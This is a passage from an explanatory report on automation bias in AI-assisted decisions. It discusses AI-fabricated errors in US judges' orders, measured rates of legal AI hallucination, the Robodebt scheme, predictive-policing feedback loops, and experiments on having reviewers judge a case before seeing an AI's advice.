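The radiologists might have found the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions harder than the others even without suggestions, so the wrong advice may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. In Greece, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers with a master's or doctoral degree and on those most confident with technology, although the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain. Long practice at the task may protect a reviewer more than general education or familiarity with computers. If so, a judge who has decided many bail cases would be better protected than a new judge who understands AI.

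Few studies have directly tested the effect of time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert's revised estimate crossed a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher.

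Experts still gave in about 7% of the time when the researchers hurried them, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. With only 38 such cases, the researchers relied on simple averages, and the difference could be chance. Neither the Allegheny study nor the teachers' experiment varied the time available, so this research has barely examined the conditions of a caseworker who has minutes for each file.

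### Do large errors get caught while small ones pass?

These studies only partly support the intuition that people catch large errors more often than small ones. People often accepted large errors in whole or in part. The Greek teachers corrected only part of the error when a mark was off by three points out of ten, and the radiologists accepted many wrong ratings with the image in front of them.

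Researchers have planted large errors, so it is mostly unknown whether people miss small ones even more often. The error in the Greek marks covered 30% of the scale, about six times the typical error of five percentage points in the Inspectorate's simulation of OxRec. Goulas and colleagues suggest that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtler ones, but they recommend testing smaller errors in future experiments. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted wrong AI scores, each at least two points from the original score, for 12 experts who were rating teaching videos. Experimenters have a good reason to plant large errors, because if a score is off by only a fraction of a point, careful experts may differ from one another by more than that, and nobody can tell whether an expert missed the error or had another opinion.

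The Allegheny data include many small errors, but De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly grouped displayed scores into broad ranges and did not separate slight errors from serious ones. Their only analysis by error size covered reports that deserved the mandatory label, where staff did as well with very large underestimates as with correct scores.

As with OxRec, a small error could matter a great deal near a cut-off, because a placement score of 17 displayed as 18 would have triggered the mandatory label. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so such near misses may account for many of the mistaken labels. Staff investigated 57% of the reports mistakenly given the label. To measure the label's effect, researchers would have to compare families with a correct score of 17 who got the label by mistake with families at 17 who did not. The published results do not make that comparison.

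No study described here planted errors of different sizes in the advice given to working judges. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest experiment with judges and a language model, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive training with or without access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built on the country's laws and rulings. At the median level of exposure, districts whose judges had both access and training specific to the tool resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. Fewer appeals are a good sign, but a losing party appeals only over errors they notice and can afford to contest. The experiment could not show how often JudgeGPT was wrong or how often judges caught its errors.

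In drafted text, changing a single word can reverse a legal rule. Such an error is hard to catch because the text still closely resembles a correct answer. According to LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI*, an article for Australian lawyers, researchers at the University of Wollongong described a "verification drift", in which people start out cautious and gradually come to trust a language model's polished answers. Checking is tiring and can take more time than the tool saves.

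American public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One had asked legal research tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable but often cited real cases for principles the cases did not contain. Searching for the case names would not have revealed these mistakes, which the lawyer found by reading the cases.

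## What happens when AI helps draft a ruling?

Judges have issued rulings with errors much more obvious than a real case cited for the wrong principle. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that named people unconnected to the case or included made-up quotations. Staff in both judges' chambers had used a language model. In each case, the losing side's lawyers found errors after the ruling was public.

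### A restraining order in Mississippi

A 2025 Mississippi law, House Bill 1193, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and several organisations challenged it in court that June. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that stopped the state from enforcing the law.

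The order listed 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, names several of them, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. They sound plausible as plaintiffs, which may be why nobody in chambers noticed. The order also listed two state officials as defendants, although nobody had sued them in those roles. It attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, such as "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". It claimed without evidence that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law. It also relied on declarations (formal written statements) from four people who appear nowhere in the case file.

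On 22 July, the state's lawyers asked Wingate to correct the record, and the plaintiffs did not object. The next day he replaced the order with a corrected version, still dated 20 July, and removed the original from the docket, the court's public file of the case.

The corrected version cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* as a 1974 decision by a federal appeals court, but no such case exists. Reporters at the news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation five days later, according to *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

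On 1 August, Wingate refused the state's request to restore the original order to the docket. He blamed "clerical errors" and wrote, "No further explanation is warranted," according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that blocked parts of the law while the case continued.

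Wingate explained the errors only after Grassley (2025), writing as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent him nine questions that October. Grassley noted that in another case assigned to Wingate, the court had made a lawyer explain under oath how nonexistent authorities got into a brief. His summary of the errors that the state's lawyers reported in July does not include an invented case, so the lawyers may have missed *Cousins* at first. They would have known who was suing the state without looking it up, but they would have had to check each citation.

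Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket, and that an early draft had then gone onto the docket by mistake, without the usual checks. This accounts for the first order, but he did not explain why the second, issued after the state's lawyers had warned him about errors, cited a nonexistent case.

### The appeal

The state appealed and asked for a new judge (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). At the hearing, one appeals judge asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

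On 22 October 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled the August injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. The majority found "extraordinarily grave errors" (Robinson, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, 2026). The court imposed no sanction on Wingate and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The blocked parts of the law did not take effect at once, because the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing (ABC News, *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal*, 2026).

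AI was only part of the reason the court cancelled the injunction and moved the case. The court was reviewing the August injunction, but the fabricated parties and quotations were in the July order. The majority also faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent, a mistake judges can make without AI. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed with both decisions but did not join the rest of the opinion.

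No one outside Wingate's chambers has established which errors came from Perplexity. The appeal court relied on his account of how the errors arose. The clerk may have written some of the false statements or added to what the tool produced.

### A withdrawn opinion in New Jersey

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. Defence lawyers pointed out errors in the opinion in a letter to the court on 22 July, and Grassley (2025) listed them in a separate letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they were not alleged to have made, including a claim to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also quoted passages from court decisions that do not contain them, and reported that other courts had refused to dismiss lawsuits they had in fact dismissed.

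The misreported outcomes are the more worrying errors for a judge deciding whether to dismiss, because they made earlier courts look more willing to let such cases continue than those courts had been.

Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a new one on 19 August with the same result. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, although both his chambers and the school prohibited it. As in Mississippi, an early draft had gone onto the docket before the usual review. The chambers ban had been verbal, and he has since put it in writing.

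It is hard to know whether the errors affected either result. Wingate maintained that they did not affect the core legal reasoning, and Neals reached the same result without them. But a judge who has already announced a result may be reluctant to change it, so an unchanged outcome is weak evidence that the errors were harmless.

Both judges removed the flawed rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them. That aim was sensible, but a notice on the first page could have achieved it, and removal makes such errors harder for outsiders to study. The Fifth Circuit called itself lucky that the state had attached a copy of Wingate's original order to a later motion. In New Jersey, the court acknowledged in a footnote to the new opinion that it had released a preliminary draft by accident. The footnote, as Neals quoted it, did not mention false quotations or AI. Grassley had overlooked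 the footnote and complained that the new opinion did not refer to the earlier one at all.

### Automation bias or a failure of procedure?

The judges' own accounts suggest that nobody reviewed the drafts in either case. The R Street Institute describes both cases as automation bias, but that would require a reviewer who trusted the drafts too much.

The clerk and the intern might have shown automation bias. The clerk was summarising a public docket and could have checked the list of plaintiffs against it. Believing a tool's summary without opening the source fits the "weak" form that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. But people also leave mistakes in rough drafts because they expect to check them later or expect a colleague to. Neither judge described what the clerk or intern had believed, so there is no way to tell which explanation applies.

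Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal that most judges discuss each issue with a clerk, ask for a first draft, and then review it very carefully. By that standard, docketing an unreviewed draft is a breakdown of procedure. Neither Wingate nor Neals made clear whether he had read his draft before it went out. A judge who read the Mississippi order without noticing 11 extra plaintiffs would have relied too heavily on the draft, though perhaps because he trusted the clerk and didn't know that software was involved.

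There are reasons to be cautious about the judges' explanation. A skipped review is less embarrassing than a failed one, because it implies that the normal process works. The two letters also don't look fully independent. The judges wrote them a day apart to the same official, and both contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," with nearly identical passages around it. That may only mean that someone helped with both letters, and it doesn't make the account false, but the agreement between them adds little evidence that the account is true.

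Wingate's replacement order is harder to explain as a draft posted by accident. His chambers corrected the errors that the state's lawyers had listed but left in a faulty citation that a quick search would have exposed. This resembles an error of omission, except that the list of problems came from lawyers, not software. It was automation bias in the strict sense if chambers ran the new order through its citation-checking tool and trusted the lack of a warning, but poor procedure if staff were in a hurry and checked only what the lawyers had complained about. The replacement took one day, which makes haste plausible, but Wingate has not described how his staff prepared it.

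The original rulings look more like failures of procedure, though the clerk and the intern may also have shown automation bias. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to attach a printed copy of every case cited. The compulsory review should help a great deal if the problem was a missing review, but if reviewers trust a polished draft, the second clerk may trust it too. The printouts are useful either way because nobody can print a case that does not exist, but somebody has to read them to notice a misdescribed case. Neals's ban on AI is less reassuring, because the intern had already ignored one.

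### How text errors differ from score errors

An officer who saw an OxRec score of 34% had a single number and no way to tell from the case file that it should have been 39%. A draft ruling is made up of many separate statements, most of which have a source that a reviewer can look up. That makes text easier to check in principle, but the work involved depends on the kind of error:

| Error in the draft | Example | What would expose it |
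|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The *Cousins* decision | A search for the case |
| Invented quotation | "Institutional bias" in House Bill 1193 | A search of the source for the words |
| Wrong outcome | A dismissed lawsuit described as continuing | Reading the court's conclusion |
| Outdated law | A repealed version of a statute | Checking which version applied at the time |
| Wrong holding | A real case cited for a rule that it does not support | Reading the case |
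| Missing fact | A summary without a witness's later correction | Reading the full record |

A draft can misstate a holding, which is what a court decided on a point of law, by only a few words. Suppose a court ruled that police need a warrant to search a phone unless there is an emergency, and a draft cites the case but omits the exception. The case exists, a quotation from it may be accurate, and the outcome may be right. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to read the decision closely enough to notice the exception, and also realise that it matters in the case at hand.

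*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) lists other errors that looking up citations will not reveal, such as applying a rule from the wrong legal system or building an invalid argument from valid sources. A clerk who confirms that every citation in a draft is real may therefore trust the draft more than the check justifies.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is nothing on the page to check. A reviewer could confirm that every sentence in a summary of a 600-page record is accurate and still not notice that it left out a witness's correction. The reviewer could find the omission only by reading the record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

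Text errors are easier to detect in one respect, because both sides' lawyers read the ruling and have their own sources. The CorMedix defendants were well placed to know that the quotations attributed to them were false. No lawyer could have recognised a wrong weight in OxRec that way. But in both American cases, the losing side complained. The winning side has little reason to search for errors in a ruling that favours it, and a person without a lawyer may lack the skill or database access to find them. The known cases are therefore probably the easier ones to catch, and they do not show how many rulings contain a slightly wrong holding.

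Correcting text is also slower than repairing a formula. Language models often make different mistakes in different drafts, so removing a false quotation from one ruling doesn't prevent errors in the next.

### How often legal AI gets the law wrong

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving false material produced by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. The problem is growing, although better detection may account for some of the increase. These figures can't be used to calculate how often the tools fail, because nobody knows how many filings and rulings used AI without a visible mistake.

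Researchers have measured error rates more directly by giving AI systems legal questions and checking the answers. Their results vary enormously:

| System | What the researchers counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial legal research tools | Queries with a hallucination | 17% to 33% |
| GPT-4, in a 2024 study | Answers about US federal court cases | 58% |
| Llama 2, in the same study | Answers about US federal court cases | 88% |
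| o3, a 2025 model, without examples in the prompt | Mentions of laws and precedents in Japanese bar exam answers | 34.7% |
| All models in the Japanese study | Mentions of precedents | 66.9% |
| All models in the Japanese study | Mentions of laws | 14.8% |

In this research, a "hallucination" is any false material that a model presents as fact, not only a fabricated citation. The commercial tools search a legal database before answering, and vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that these tools produced at least one hallucination in 17% to 33% of queries, whereas *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* appears to describe the same result as a rate of false citations. If some of the errors were misstatements about real cases, the second description would make invented cases seem more common than the evaluation found.

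*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which reports the results for GPT-4 and Llama 2, notes that models have improved greatly since then. But *Commit or Abstain?* describes a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. The comparison does not show how accurate the several models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.1 are, but it does show that a court should not assume an upgrade has made its drafting tool safer.

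The Japanese figures come from *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which separates errors by type of legal source. An annotator read 189 answers by language models and checked every mention of a law or precedent. A mention counted as a hallucination if, for example, it included a quotation that contradicted the original. The models were wrong about precedents more than four times as often as about laws. Criminal procedure had the fewest mentions of any subject (278) and the highest error rate (41.4%), which is worrying for criminal courts. These rates may not apply to English-language law, where models have probably been trained on far more court decisions.

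None of the rates in the table separates invented cases from real cases that a model misdescribed. A court would need both rates to judge how much reading its reviewers have to do.

Even deciding whether a citation is real can be difficult, because genuine citations can look invented if the registry used to check them is incomplete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* tested four systems by looking up their citations in a national legal registry. Between 15% and 21% of the citations appeared to be false when checked against a version of the registry from May 2026. When the researchers checked the same text against a version they derived from the same source ten weeks later, the rate was between 0.1% and 1.1%, and the systems ranked in a different order. The study estimated that a registry would need about 9.6 million records before all four systems' results came within five percentage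 points of their final values.

This finding casts some doubt on any published rate that depends on automatic lookups. It also means that a clerk's failed search does not prove that a case is fake. In *Cousins*, the volume and page number did not lead to the case either, which makes it much safer to conclude that the case was fake.

Low error rates can still produce many faulty rulings. If a tool gets 1% of citations wrong, and the errors are independent, a ruling with 40 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one bad citation (1 − 0.99^40). Courts may also have more documents to check if AI makes drafting easier. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations and argues that checking could become more work even if models improve. For example, if the error rate halved while the number of citations tripled, courts would face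 50% more errors.

### Experiments with judges and AI drafts

Some experiments have had AI models decide cases in place of judges. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges, who were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant facts. It behaved more like the law students who had decided the same cases. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated another experiment of this kind with GPT-5 and found no sign of hallucinations or logical errors in its legal reasoning.

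These results seem to conflict with the high error rates in legal research. The difference is probably that the experiments supplied all the materials needed to decide the case, so the model did not have to find or remember any law. The Japanese study is consistent with this explanation, since models made fewer errors when the researchers added legal provisions to examples in the prompt. A court might therefore get much more reliable drafts by giving a model the complete file and the relevant cases than by asking it to do research.

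But the Mississippi clerk used Perplexity to summarise a docket, a task for which the correct information was available, and the order still named the wrong parties. It is unclear whether the tool had the full docket or had collected fragments from the open web. Short, tidy experimental materials are also easier to handle than a real case file, where parties join and leave and lawyers file several versions of the same document.

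A model's accuracy does not show that judges can catch the errors it makes. In the large Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT by Mehmood and colleagues, judges used AI in their actual work. Some of the judges with access to JudgeGPT were trained to use it, while others had only general training on technology and law. Those with specific training were more likely to adopt the tool and used it more. That is useful for a court that wants its staff to use AI, but using the tool more does not mean that judges check its output better.

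Conditions in Pakistan also differ from those in the two American chambers. According to The Decoder, the country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its judges have no support staff. Only about a quarter had used a large language model before the trial. A Pakistani judge who drafts with JudgeGPT has no law clerk to check the citations, so any mistake the judge misses stays in the ruling until one of the parties finds it.

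None of these experiments measured how many planted errors judges catch in a draft, so the best evidence on how reviewers handle faulty AI text comes from other professions, such as the physicians whose diagnostic scores fell when ChatGPT's suggestions contained mistakes. Judges may do better because they routinely check authorities. They may also do worse on long drafts, and the physicians' results are a poor guide there because each physician reviewed only six short cases, far less material than a draft with thirty citations.

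## How do small errors grow across stages and cases?

A mistake that a judge or caseworker misses usually passes to someone else, and it can grow in four ways. Errors accumulate when each stage of handling a file adds its own. One fault can repeat in every case a program handles. People can reuse an output, and a later reader may mistake the copies for independent confirmation. Decisions based on an output can also end up in the data that developers use to train or test the next version.

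The main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. It used a simple automated calculation, not AI, but it shows accumulation, repetition and reuse on a very large scale.

### Errors along a chain

Suppose a file goes through five steps: a clerk records a conviction, a database transfers it, a probation officer answers the risk tool's questions, the software calculates a score, and someone copies the score into a report. If each step has a 2% error rate and the errors are independent, about 9.6% of files (1 − 0.98^5) will contain at least one error. With ten such steps, about 18% would.

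The errors may not be independent, because some files are difficult at every step, such as those of people who share a name with someone else or have records in several states. If the same 2% of files went wrong at all five steps, only 2% would contain an error, but each of those would contain five. If no file went wrong twice, 10% would contain an error. Many of these errors, such as a misspelt street name, would also be harmless, but a missing conviction might change a risk score.

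### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian welfare recipients with irregular work had to report what they earned each fortnight, and the law based their benefit on that fortnight's actual income. The tax office held only what employers had reported, often as one total for the year. Robodebt compared the two sets of records. When they didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the software used income averaging, which divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

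For example, a person might earn $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights (all amounts are in Australian dollars), then lose the job and claim benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The year's income is $26,000, and averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. The person truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under invented rules that pay $500 a fortnight and take away 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 would cut the payment to $50. The software would calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $6,435 for a person who owes nothing.

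Every input to this calculation was correct, and so was the division. Averaging put the income $1,000 too low in each of the first 13 fortnights and $1,000 too high in each of the last 13, so the errors cancelled out over the year. But the person received no benefits in the first half of the year, so only the errors in the second half affected the debt.

Students were especially exposed to errors from income averaging. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report on the method for the public inquiry into Robodebt, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

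### The checks that Robodebt removed

That inquiry, a Royal Commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview, which describes how the Department of Human Services had previously handled mismatches. Staff picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply more specific pay records.

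Robodebt removed most of this work. Recipients had to go online and disprove the employer's figure themselves, for periods up to about five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of cases it had previously reviewed in a year.

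In the new process, one failure could lead to another. The department wrote to old addresses, so some people never saw the letter. If they didn't reply, the software averaged their income. The software also sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice. Some people first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The five-step calculation above assumes independent errors, but here someone who had moved house was more likely to get a debt based on averaged income and less likely to hear about it in time to object.

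Replying did not always help. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the employer's total because it was right for the year, but nobody had warned them that the software would then spread that amount across fortnights in which they had not worked.

The department had evidence of these problems before the full launch. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond. In 2014 its staff had compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% of the averaged debts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not measure the size of the differences, but it should have made clear that averaging was not a close substitute for checking.

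### How many people and how much money?

A clerk who makes random mistakes in 2% of 20,000 files gets 400 wrong. A wrong rule affects every file it applies to, so the number of people harmed grows with the caseload. The probation service, for example, uses OxRec 43,500 times a year. Under Robodebt, the government initially planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and later added five more years.

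By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. When the government abandoned the debts in 2020, it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the Royal Commission, estimated that the scheme had raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, including some the authorities had not pursued for payment.

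The government had budgeted for savings of $4.8 billion, but the Royal Commission put the actual savings at about $406 million and the costs at $971 million. After several class actions, the total cost to the government had passed $2.4 billion by June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### When copies look like confirmation

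A risk score can reach a judge several times. The probation report gives the score, the officer adopts it in an assessment, and the prosecutor quotes the officer. The judge then has three documents that describe the defendant as high risk.

Suppose an assessor is four times as likely to say "high risk" about someone who is high risk as about someone who isn't. A judge who starts at even odds should be 80% sure after one such assessment. Three independent assessments would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and make the judge more than 98% sure. But if the officer and the prosecutor only repeated the score, the judge should still be 80% sure. An officer who interviewed the defendant before agreeing with the score adds some evidence, though less than one who interviewed the defendant and never saw the score.

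In Robodebt, officials reused an assurance about the averaging method. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began examining the scheme in 2017, the department obtained new advice that supported averaging as a last resort. The department's head then signed a letter saying the scheme met legal requirements, without knowing of the 2014 advice or asking whether there was any earlier advice.

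The Ombudsman gave that letter substantial weight and reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Both departments then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, and officials told a new minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's accuracy. Much of that seemingly independent opinion rested on the departments' own assurances.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and that another had misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence of automation bias among senior officials, several of whom had been warned about averaging, but better evidence of how hard it is for an outsider to check a system using only what its owner supplies.

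### Decisions that change the data

A tool can also influence the records that people later use to judge it. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. They built a mathematical model to explain why such software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

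In a simplified example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records list 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol finds a new incident every second day. After 100 days, A has 110 recorded incidents and B still has 40. A's share has risen from 60% to 73% although crime has not changed, and more data of this kind will only make the software look more accurate.

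Residents also report crimes themselves, which gives the software some information from places that police rarely visit. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the loop but cannot remove it. Their solution changes only the data going into the software, giving less weight to incidents that police discover in places they visit often. If patrols spend 80% of their days in A and 20% in B, an incident they find in A should count a quarter as much as one in B. In the model, this kind of correction lets the software learn the true crime rates.

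The study concerns policing, but a similar loop could affect risk scores in court. In a hypothetical example, 30% of released defendants in each of two groups commit a new offence. The tool wrongly labels one group high risk, so officers supervise it closely and detect 80% of its offences, compared with 50% in the other group. The records would show reoffending rates of 24% and 15%. Researchers who validated the tool against those records would conclude that it had correctly identified the riskier group, and developers who retrained it on them would build the difference into the next version. The policing model cannot show how often this happens in real courts.

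### Can later stages correct errors?

Errors do not always compound, but an extra stage of review reduces them only if it removes more than it adds. In the chain of five steps, 9.6% of files contained an error. A reviewer who corrects half of those files and introduces a mistake into 2% of the good ones reduces the share to about 6.6%. If the reviewer corrects only a tenth of the faulty files and still introduces mistakes at the same rate, the share rises to about 10.5%.

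To do that, reviewers need information that does not come from the faulty output, as the Allegheny hotline staff had when they listened to calls and read county records. They also need authority to reopen the matter. In Robodebt, most of the people who might have corrected the error lacked one or the other:

| Who | Independent information | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Own work history, but often no payslips | Only their own debt, if they could disprove it |
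| Compliance officer | The recipient's file | Could raise concerns with managers |
| Ombudsman | Limited by what the departments disclosed | Could recommend changes |
| First-tier tribunal | Recipient's evidence and its own reading of the law | The debt in the case before it |
| Federal Court | Evidence and legal argument from both sides | Could rule on the method |

Adding a person to the process did not solve the problem. In 2017 the government introduced a manual step before the department could use averaging, but averaging still contributed to between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years. A staff member who applies the wrong rule to the same annual total gets the same wrong answer as the software.

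The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, did correct individual debts. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances of the case. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, held that the method was unlawful.

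These rulings did not stop the scheme because each settled only one person's debt. The first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. An appeal would have taken the issue to a second tier that usually did publish, but the department never appealed. One internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department complied with rulings in individual cases but kept using averaging in the rest, on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected it.

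The official in charge of appeals told the Royal Commission that she had not read Carney's ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). That is about 33 decisions per person a year, although the staff had other work. The excuse is even weaker for this ruling, because the department's summary of Robodebt cases included it by May 2017.

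Correcting one case can even help the underlying fault persist. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. A second challenge, by Deanna Amato, was harder to end this way. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, had by then concluded that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November 2019 the government stopped relying solely on averaging and settled Amato's case, with a court declaration that her debt had no valid basis.

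Kyrou argues that reforms to the tribunal would have forced a response to the problem by March 2017. The reforms require the tribunal's president to report systemic problems to ministers, allow the tribunal to compel an agency to attend, and make it publish important rulings. A senior panel can also issue decisions that other members must consider. Kyrou accepts that a department could still settle a case to avoid a ruling by that panel, as Human Services tried to do with Masterton. The duty to report systemic problems is more promising, because settling one case does not remove a pattern the tribunal has already seen in hundreds of others.

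## What helps a reviewer catch errors?

A tribunal can report a pattern of errors only after somebody notices that individual decisions are wrong. Researchers have proposed several ways to help reviewers notice errors, such as changing the order in which they see information or adding a second reader. There is little evidence from legal tasks, and it comes from members of the public playing the part of judges or officials. Most of the other evidence comes from medicine or from online experiments on subjects such as food and spelling.

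### Judging before seeing the advice

One proposal is to have reviewers record their own answer before the software displays its score, so the score cannot anchor them. The agency also learns what reviewers would have decided alone, which the Dutch probation service never recorded for OxRec.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this on a legal task in two online experiments that imitated RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see RisCanvi's rating and then confirm or modify it, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

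In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement of high, medium or low. The others gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it.

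| | Rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement right in the case with a wrong rating | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Decision right while the wrong rating was on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Own judgement right in both cases with a correct rating | 63.2% | 35.1% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged the case much better than people who had, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw it. Of the 74 people who judged the case first, 49 were right before seeing the rating and only 32 were right afterward. The remaining gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

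Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating outright. Another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong because the witness statements all pointed one way. "Medium" may have seemed a reasonable compromise between the witnesses and a system of unknown accuracy. An agency that counted only outright acceptance of the wrong rating would have found a rate of 17% and missed the larger effect, the 67 "medium" ratings.

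In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases, three of them with a wrong rating, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, while people who had already seen the wrong rating put it at 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The wrong rating moved judgements by nine or ten points, although the researchers had removed the ambiguous statements to make the cases easy. The people who had judged first again lost their advantage once they saw the ratings. Only 31.3% of them decided all three wrongly rated cases correctly, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

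Reviewers who judge a case first also do so without the benefit of good advice. In the first experiment, this made people much less likely to get both of the correctly rated cases right. The second experiment, which was larger and used a finer scale, found no such significant difference. How much extra time judging first takes depends on the reviewer. A judge who reads the whole file anyway needs little, but an official who normally only glances at the score would have much more work to do.

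An earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, was more encouraging. Participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise theirs.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may help, but reviewers can lose the benefit if they are free to change their own answer afterwards. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, with the AI as a second opinion, and that someone else should settle any disagreement. Their experiments did not test that last step, which may matter most.

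### Making people slow down

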